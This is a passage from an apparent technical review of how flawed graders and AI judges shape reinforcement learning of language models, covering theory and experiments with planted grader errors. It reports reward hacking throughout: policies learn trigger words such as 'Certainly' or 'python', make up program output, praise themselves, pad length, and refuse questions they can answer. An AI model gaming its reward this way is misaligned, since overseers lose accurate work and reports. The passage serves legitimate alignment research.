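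Many graders return only pass or fail, and a random mistake then can't average zero. A correct answer can only lose by a mistake and a wrong one can only gain. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it fails. If mistakes depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct, then the expected reward is

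$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this relation. A grader that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones gives an average of 0.1 to wrong answers and 0.8 to correct ones. The gap between them is 0.7, where a perfect grader would give 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves only the factor

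$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this factor does to GRPO over time. In their simplest model, the policy gives a wrong answer with probability $p$, which changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without learning, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as $J$ stays positive, a noisier grader delays the outcome but does not change it, a result that Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". The delay can be long. Late in training with a perfect grader, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. If the grader also rejects some correct answers, the share falls only as $1/t$.

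That result assumes no KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with a penalty, random flips leave the policy with strictly lower final accuracy, though still better than the reference policy. The exponential formula shows why, if we ignore GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The odds of a correct answer are multiplied by $e^{J/\beta}$, compared with $e^{1/\beta}$ under a perfect grader. For a policy that starts at 50% correct with β = 0.5, the optimum is 88% with a perfect grader and 77% with $J$ = 0.6, and more training does not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by noting that only one assumes a KL penalty.

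The factor $J$ can be high even when a grader has a flaw that ruins training. Suppose a judge passes 85% of ordinary correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but passes 95% of all answers, right or wrong, that start with a certain phrase. If 1% of answers start that way, the average false-positive rate is 5.9% and $J$ is about 0.79. Under the theory of random flips, training should go well. But an answer with the phrase earns more reward on average than an ordinary correct one, so training favors the phrase. Once the policy uses it every time, correct and wrong answers earn the same average reward, $J$ is zero, and training no longer favors correct answers.

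Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on an answer's content in this way. They show that correcting for average error rates then leaves part of the bias, because the errors are correlated with the answers the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi found no theory of how GRPO behaves under errors that a policy can learn to trigger, and they call this the field's largest gap. Experiments with planted errors currently provide more direct evidence than theory does.

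### How GRPO enlarges a small bias

Rad and colleagues' equation divides $J$ by the standard deviation of the rewards because GRPO's advantage formula also divides by that standard deviation. This division magnifies small gaps between graded scores, as in the earlier example of four answers.

Suppose a group has eight equally good answers, and the judge gives 0.70 to the four in plain prose and 0.72 to the four with headings. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 for plain prose and +1 for headings. If a group for another prompt has four wrong answers scored 0 and four correct answers scored 1, the advantages are also −1 and +1. The algorithm therefore reinforces headings on the first prompt as strongly as it reinforces correctness on the second.

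The effect is smaller when the answers also differ in quality. If half the answers still get the 0.02 bonus for headings, and true quality varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, headings are worth an advantage of only 0.2. This rises to 0.63 at a standard deviation of 0.03, to 1.4 at 0.01, and to 2 when all the answers are equally good. So training reinforces the bias most on prompts where the policy has little else to learn, which may include most prompts late in training.

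*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, a 2026 analysis of GRPO, notes that when a group has only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. A bonus of 0.001 for one of two otherwise equal answers therefore counts as much as a bonus of 0.5. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), on models that learn to bluff, describes the same effect in larger groups, where nearly equal rewards produce a large push towards the behaviour with the slightly higher reward.

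The division also weakens the KL penalty. Dividing the reward, but not the penalty, by a standard deviation of σ has the same effect on a prompt as replacing β with βσ. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, then β = 0.2 acts like β = 0.02 would on the raw scores, which is the column in the earlier table where a feature rises from 10% to 94%. The equivalence is only approximate over a whole run because σ changes as the policy does, but it means that β values from different recipes are comparable only if the recipes scale rewards in the same way.

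Random noise grows too. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which analyses training collapse in AI agents, shows that the minimum variance of the update on a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes a similar argument for graded scores that are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. Unlike an enlarged bias, the enlarged noise can still cancel out over many prompts.

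Dividing by the standard deviation can also introduce a bias that isn't in the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies models trained to predict the probability of chance outcomes, with a reward that should favour honest estimates. Standard GRPO made the models overconfident because it overestimated the advantage of extreme predictions, while GRPO without the division produced calibrated ones. A stated probability isn't the same as a confident tone, but the result suggests that some increases in confidence may come from the training algorithm rather than the judge.

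Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", subtracts the group's mean but drops the division. In the example with headings, its advantages are −0.01 and +0.01, a fiftieth of the −0.5 and +0.5 in the group with right and wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division, not the subtraction, as the step that changes what the algorithm optimizes. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proposes changing the division and skipping prompts on which all the answers score nearly the same to reduce reward hacking in image generators.

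Neither change removes the judge's preference. Dr. GRPO keeps a bonus of 0.02 in proportion to differences in quality, but the bonus still pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt. The effect of the division also varies. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates that the division can shift the balance between two answers at which training settles by up to 0.19, and the policies trained in its experiments came within 0.01 of that prediction. In several of its other tests, the division changed little.

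### When true quality stops rising

In the bell-curve model, quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, even though the judge makes errors. But Gao and colleagues found that optimizing too far against a reward model lowered the gold score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines which assumptions lead to each outcome. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

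Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true value plus error, and ask how often extreme errors occur. Error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise, as in a bell curve. If true value and error are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without bound as the KL penalty's weight, β, approaches zero. If error is heavy-tailed and true value is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence, and no more true value than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

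A policy can raise its average score by making very rare, vastly overrated answers slightly less rare. Suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one answer in a million scores above 100. A policy that gives such answers 1% of its probability gains at least about 1 in average score and adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. Giving 0.01% to answers that score above 10,000 produces the same gain and adds only 0.002 nats. With an exponential tail, the same two changes add 0.94 and 1.0 nats, because the extreme answers are so improbable to begin with. A KL penalty can therefore restrain the policy when tails are light, but not when they are heavy.

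These theorems show that such policies exist, but they don't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training would increase both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case true value might rise too. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random text and text from a chat model, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for text that one of the reward models overrated, but found nothing useful to a policy. Producing the best example 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

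An AI judge that scores from 1 to 10 cannot give an absurdly high score, so this form of catastrophe cannot occur in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues list bounding the reward as one way to prevent it. But a feature can still rise from 10% to 94% of answers under a bounded score, because a bonus of 0.1 fits within the scale.

If reward models have light tails, the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the judge's errors are not independent of true value. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge errs only on answers within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Yet among answers with a proxy score above 4, overrated average ones outnumber excellent ones by several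 hundred to one. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected answers falls back to the overall average.

Length violates the assumption in a more familiar way. Extra length improves an answer while it adds missing steps and warnings, but makes it worse once the answer becomes repetitive or buries its main point. A judge that rewards length for its own sake therefore overrates answers most when their length has already lowered their quality.

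In this illustrative example, ℓ is length measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's mean. True quality varies as $-0.025(\ell - 1)^2$, so it peaks one standard deviation above that mean. The judge's score is true quality plus $0.1\,\ell$. The exponential formula gives the best policy at each β, and both right-hand columns show changes from the reference policy.

| β | Mean length | Judge's score | True quality |
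|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.073 | +0.023 |
| 0.10 | +1.0 | +0.133 | +0.033 |
| 0.05 | +1.5 | +0.181 | +0.031 |
| 0.025 | +2.0 | +0.217 | +0.017 |
| 0.0125 | +2.4 | +0.236 | −0.004 |
| 0.005 | +2.7 | +0.246 | −0.027 |

The judge's score rises all the way down the table. True quality rises until the mean length is a little past the best value, then falls, and at β = 0.0125 it drops below its starting point. This is overoptimization, and it happens here without heavy tails, noise or strange answers.

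A smaller bias would do much less damage. If the judge added only $0.02\,\ell$, mean length would never exceed 1.4 standard deviations, however weak the penalty. Quality would end 0.046 above its starting point, close to the 0.050 gain from training with an unbiased judge. The outcome depends on the size of the bonus relative to how sharply quality falls when answers run too long. A policy trained with a slightly biased judge can therefore write answers that are noticeably too long but still better than those it wrote before training.

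## Experiments with errors planted in the grader

Nobody knows all the errors of a real AI judge, so when a policy trained against one changes, it is hard to tell which error caused the change. Experimenters avoid this problem by adding one error to a grader they trust. They then know what the error is and how often it occurs, and they can still use the original grader to measure the policy's true quality.

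### Random flips

The simplest error to plant is a random swap of pass and fail. In an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), which Gupta and Joshi summarize, the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% under a correct grader. With reversals on 50% of questions, the model learned nothing. The theory of random flips fits both results, because reversing a share $p$ of verdicts gives $J = 1 - 2p$, which is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%.

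The theory does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar split between models when some entries in the answer key were replaced with the model's own most common wrong answer. Up to 30% wrong entries did little damage in most settings. Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science but degraded at 50% on graph problems, and Llama also degraded at 50%. On mathematics, Llama's training reward hardly changed as the key got worse, which suggests it was learning the wrong answers.

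The damage also depends on whether the errors affect single answers or whole groups. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code and flipped the unit test results, sometimes for one answer and sometimes for every answer to a prompt. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping only 10% of single answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all sixteen answers in a group fail, flipping the whole group makes them all pass, and there is still no update. Flipping just one gives that answer an advantage of about 3.9, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

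In experiments on code, Rad and colleagues broadly confirmed their prediction that learning stops at $J = 0$. They also found that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. At $J = 0.3$, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 under a clean grader. The training recipe also matters. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, but their training left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

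Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips do not resemble the graders people use, which are mostly rules that return the same verdict every time. When they trained on an answer key meant to contain only a model's own wrong answers, the policy ended 9 points lower on MATH-500, though 16.4% of those answers turned out to be right. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* redrew its flips each time a prompt came up again, and it states that these flips do not model persistent blind spots. An AI judge's errors do persist, so a policy's tolerance for random flips is little indication of how it will respond to those errors.

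### Trigger words in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the grader that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check the answers exactly. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps per run. At each step, the model answered 64 questions four times each. No question was repeated, so a policy could not gain by memorizing which answers the grader overrated.

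The table gives the average percentage of right answers on 500 new questions, as scored by the exact program.

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails right answers that contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
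| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's final score by at most 3.4 points. OLMo's was 13.5 points lower when the grader marked half its right answers wrong, but every run stopped at a fixed step, so the table doesn't show whether OLMo would have caught up. Part of the gain in every successful row probably comes from less random sampling, because the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words.

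Consistent false negatives did little harm because the policy could avoid them. Policies trained with an exact grader normally used the formatting mark in the table, which opens a displayed formula in the typesetting language LaTeX. When the grader failed correct answers that contained the mark, the policies stopped using it and kept learning. Egashira and colleagues also tried a much harsher rule that failed every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but repeated words until the language-detection program misclassified the text. Both became more accurate after a delay, so a grader's error can leave an obvious habit in a policy that still learns the task.

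False positives were worse. When the grader accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, which left the policy little to learn from. Egashira and colleagues also tested a grader that accepted near misses only above the right value or only below it, which halved the accepted range. This grader made fewer errors on the untrained model's answers but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo, apparently because it pushed them towards overestimates or underestimates.

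#### "Certainly" and "python"

The two trigger words earned the same reward but led to very different policies. With "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with the word and then did the arithmetic mostly as before. Accuracy stopped improving because any answer that began this way passed, but the policy largely kept its ability to solve the problems. When Qwen wrote sixteen answers to each question, at least one was right for 90% of questions, compared with 91% after training with the exact grader.

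The grader rewarded only the word "python", but training also reinforced what usually came with it. The policy learned to write a short program followed by a block that looks like the program's output. Nothing runs the program, so the policy made up the number in that block. In one example, it gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637. Even with sixteen answers per question, the policy got at least one right for only 4% of questions.

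Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, it is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would have under the exact grader. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. To test whether it predicts the outcome, the researchers took three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's answers and trained about 60 policies, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show the pattern.

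| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions, which contain those words, and never gave an answer. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Even the rarer ones spread, because they became more frequent along with correct arithmetic. A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, and training then went almost as well as with the exact grader.

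That last result departs from the exponential formula, which treats every answer separately. About a fifth of the untrained model's answers were right. If training had removed the failing answers and kept the others in their original proportions, "let me verify" would have grown from 5.9% of answers to about a quarter. The phrase vanished instead, probably because an update that favours correct arithmetic also changes the probability of every phrase that tends to come with good or bad arithmetic. If the policy learns the real task quickly enough, it can lose a trait that a small directional error in the grader rewards.

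The two predictors are of limited practical use because calculating conditional advantage requires a correct grader and a list of triggers to check. A developer who had both would have little need for the prediction.

#### When the trigger is rare or unreliable

A policy can exploit a flaw in the grader only if it sometimes writes the output that triggers it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never produced the word, so training went as if the grader had no flaw.

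Triggers that worked only some of the time did less damage. When "python" earned a pass in 80% of cases, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies ignored the word and learned almost normally. An answer with the trigger then earns 0.5 on average, so using it raises the reward only while the policy gets fewer than half its sums right.

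Errors triggered by length were also harder to exploit than errors triggered by a word. In one set of runs, the grader passed any answer whose length was within a certain range. In most of these runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and the main effect was a delay. Wide ranges, and ranges close to the length that policies reached under the exact grader, did more harm. Hitting a range is probably harder than writing more, so this is weak evidence about a judge that prefers longer answers.

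The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms (including Dr. GRPO) and a larger model, OLMo3-32B. Egashira and colleagues also tried bringing back the exact grader for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that would otherwise have plateaued, but the "python" runs needed one step in two. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, because the exact grader didn't penalize the trigger.

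### A bonus for one feature

An arithmetic checker only passes or fails an answer, while many AI judges give graded scores against a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment for such judges called CHERRL. One judge scores the answer against its rubric, and another checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward is

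$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B played both judges. "Clean" only means that the score contains no added bonus, since Qwen3.5-27B presumably has biases of its own. As a check, two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

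The main runs used α = 0.5, and the researchers also tried 0.3 and 1.0. None of these bonuses is small. With a bonus of 0.5, an answer that earns half marks on the rubric ties with a perfect answer that lacks the feature. Under the exponential formula with β = 0.05, that bonus would multiply the feature's odds by about 22,000, compared with 1.5 for a bonus of 0.02. The CHERRL runs therefore show how a trait grows once a judge strongly favours it, but not how small a bias would be enough to produce that growth. The arithmetic experiments have the same limitation, because their trigger words earned full marks by themselves.

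#### Eight settings

The four features were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed three-part structure. The bonus for particular words rewarded closings such as "feel free" on HealthBench, and "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. A warm tone meant blessings and kind closing remarks. Combining the four features with the two sets of prompts made eight settings.

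The researchers counted a takeover as having started once the average bonus reached about 0.1 (meaning roughly a fifth of all answers had the feature) and the feature appeared in 15–30% of the highest-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most common result as the onset step, with the earliest and latest results as its range.

| Prompts | Feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
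|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | none | |
| HealthBench | Fixed structure | none | |

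In two of the eight settings, the feature never became dominant, despite a bonus equal to half the grading scale. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely included good wishes in an instruction-following task or divided a medical answer into three parts, so training had few examples to reinforce. They think longer training might have changed this, but they did not test it.

#### What decides when a trait takes off

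For the other six settings, the researchers explain the timing by how closely the feature went with good answers early in training. The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature among successful answers with the odds among the rest:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{s\,(1 - u)}{u\,(1 - s)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of successful answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) that have the feature, and $u$ is the share among the rest. The ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any takeover. The value of 0.53 for self-praise on VerInstruct means the odds of self-praise were about half as high among successful answers as among the others. Features with a low ratio took over later, presumably because training on the rubric suppressed them while the bonus encouraged them.

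Six runs are few, and the odds ratios don't fully predict the order, since the feature with the highest ratio was the third to take over. The size of the bonus also mattered. For particular words on HealthBench, the onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0, while the odds ratios were 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87. Still, the explanation agrees with the arithmetic experiments, where what happened to a trait also depended on how often the untrained policy showed it and whether it tended to come with good answers.

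After onset, most traits spread fast, but fixed structure spread slowly. On VerInstruct it took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, and raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 hardly changed this. Particular words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. To find out why, Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature. It succeeded in all attempts for particular words, 99% for warm tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for fixed structure. A trait that is hard for the policy to produce seems to spread slowly however much the judge rewards it.

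#### What the traits cost

The researchers tested the trained policies on the benchmark closest to each set of prompts. IFBench measures how exactly a model follows instructions.

| Bonus in training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Fixed structure | 27.3 | |
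| Warm tone | | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

A bonus for any of the traits made the policy do worse than training without a bonus. On HealthBench, the policies rewarded for particular words and for warm tone still did slightly better than before training, but the bonus had removed most of the gain. Rewarding self-praise lowered performance the most in both columns, and self-praise was also the trait least associated with good answers.

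The policy trained on VerInstruct to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which an AI judge compares pairs of answers, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences that the policy learned to satisfy.

### A doubt about one kind of question

The planted errors described so far were large in that each one earned a lot of reward. Errors also differ in how many training examples they affect. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports a case in which only twelve verdicts out of 750 were enough to have an effect.

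The experiments used 814 runs, with many different graders, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always received 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward only when the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used GRPO with a KL penalty and went through its 750 questions about five times.

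The AI judges were five open models of about the same size as the policies, and each returned a probability that the answer was right. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies trained against it learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore also tested higher thresholds, the strictest of which made a judge accept only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At that setting, a judge rejects many answers that it rates as probably right. For example, the Qwen judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but acceptance required more than 0.98.

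#### Errors about single answers

To test errors with no pattern, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, selected by hashing the text of the question and answer. By the end of training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, as expected by chance. The policy had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted for individual training questions and had learned no pattern it could use on new ones.

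Real judges' errors about single answers also carried over poorly to new questions. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones. Correct verdicts carried over poorly too. Training with an answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than training with a grader that knew no answers.

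#### Twelve verdicts on former states

A pattern of errors that a policy could recognize from the question had a very different effect. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted 13–45% of right answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire, compared with 54–92% of those about present-day states.

Yue and Vance tested the trained policies on 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former capitals. After training against any of four judges at the strictest setting, it answered "I don't know" when asked for 89–98% of those capitals, but for only 1–6% of the present-day capitals it knew. Qwen refused 53–82% of the former capitals it had known. The policies still knew most of the answers they withheld. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know",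 Llama gave the right capital for about 95% of those it had refused, and Qwen for 90%.

Strictness alone explains part of this. One grader used no judge and rejected right answers at random. Its policies said "I don't know" as often overall as the judge-trained policies, and Llama still refused 50% of the former capitals and Qwen 19%. The rest came from which answers the judges rejected.

The training set contained twelve questions about former capitals that the policy answered correctly. To test whether these caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced one judge with a fixed list of its rejections and set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand, changing nothing else.

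| Rejected among the twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The percentages are shares of the former capitals that the policy knew before training. Each is the average of two runs, which sometimes differed a lot. With none of the twelve rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other 54%. But for both models, every run with all twelve rejected lost more of the capitals than any run with none rejected.

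The contrast was even clearer with a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Averaged over three runs each, Llama refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when this grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. With both versions, it said "I don't know" to only 6–8% of ordinary test questions. The two versions differed only in those twelve verdicts, none of which concerned a capital in the test, so the experiment shows about as firmly as such an experiment can that the verdicts caused the difference in refusals.

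#### How a doubt became a refusal

The policies were often more biased than the judges that trained them. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama policy it trained refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. At the strictest setting, Llama refused to name 62–95% of the former capitals that its judge would have accepted, depending on the judge.

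The reward probably encourages this. Any answer whose probability from the judge falls below the threshold gets a reward of 0, whether the judge rated it almost certainly right or plainly wrong. In a group of eight with four rejected answers and four of "I don't know", the advantages are −1 and +1, so the update pushes the policy fully towards refusing and carries no information about how strong the judge's doubt was. The policy also has no access to the judge's probability for a new question, but it can detect that the question asks about a former state.

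The same process can also make a policy refuse questions less often than its judge rejects right answers to them. With the more lenient threshold, the OLMo judge still rejected 44% of Llama's right answers about former states, but the policies trained against it refused only 7% of those questions. For each kind of question, Llama seems to have moved toward always refusing or always answering, depending on which verdict was more common in training. Qwen did this less, and usually refused questions about former capitals less often than its judge rejected right answers to them.

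Ordinary monitoring would miss the loss because the judges changed which questions the policies refused, while the total stayed about the same. At the strictest setting, policies trained by judges refused to give a known answer on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. Yue and Vance found a similar loss beyond former capitals, on new questions of the form "In what country is X?" The judges' policies refused 83% of those whose answers Llama had been sure of, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

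Combining judges did not help. Yue and Vance let five judges vote and set their thresholds so that the majority accepted 35% of answers. The vote distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did, but it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers about former capitals. Policies trained with it refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they could name before. The judges' errors overlapped. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A looser vote rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers did not train with it.

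A grader with no bias about former states did much better. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy and, if at least 20 agreed, used the majority answer as the key. Policies trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with the real answer key, and they refused only 9–11% of the questions about former capitals.

These results all concern short factual answers. Yue and Vance also tried to test whether a doubt would spread in the same way when the policy had to decide which requests to refuse, but they could not because the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

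#### Long answers

The form of an answer doesn't depend on the question, so a policy can use the same form on any question. Yue and Vance tested this with a grader that accepted right answers and 80% of wrong answers that were at least five words long. In all 8 runs, the policy gave longer answers to new questions too. They measured transfer as the effect on new questions divided by the effect on training questions. It was 0.67 for long answers, 0.01 for the arbitrary wrong answers, and about 0.8 for rejections that fell on recognizable kinds of question. No answer could exceed 32 tokens, so "long" is relative here.

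One of the unmodified judges, OLMo, also spread a habit, which in this case helped. After training against it, Llama answered one set of questions in full sentences, about twice as long as its earlier answers. It now correctly answered roughly a third of the questions it had previously got wrong, mostly because the sentence contained a corrected year or place.

The KL penalty kept most of these policies close to where they started. In one of three runs without it, a policy built on a Granite model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

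## Training against unmodified judges: longer, surer and more polished answers

When nobody has planted an error in the judge, researchers must infer what it rewarded from what the trained policy writes. They also need a measure of quality other than the judge's own score.

### A panel that checks the judge

The most detailed measurements come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy against gpt-4o-mini and another against the more accurate gpt-oss-120b.

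GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training, supplied the second measure. They come from different companies, so they are less likely to all share one model's quirks. They graded the same answers against the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between the two scores comes from how the graders applied the criteria. The researchers call this verifier failure.

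To follow it over time, they looked every 25 training steps at the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met, and asked how much of that new credit was false:

$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the judge newly credits it and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, $E$ is 40%. $E$ probably understates false credit, because it doesn't count a criterion as falsely credited if even one panel member disagrees with the rejection.

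| Field and judge | Growth in answer length | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, gpt-4o-mini | 4.1 times | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | 2.8 times | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, gpt-4o-mini | 2.4 times | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 1.6 times | 19–28%, no upward trend |

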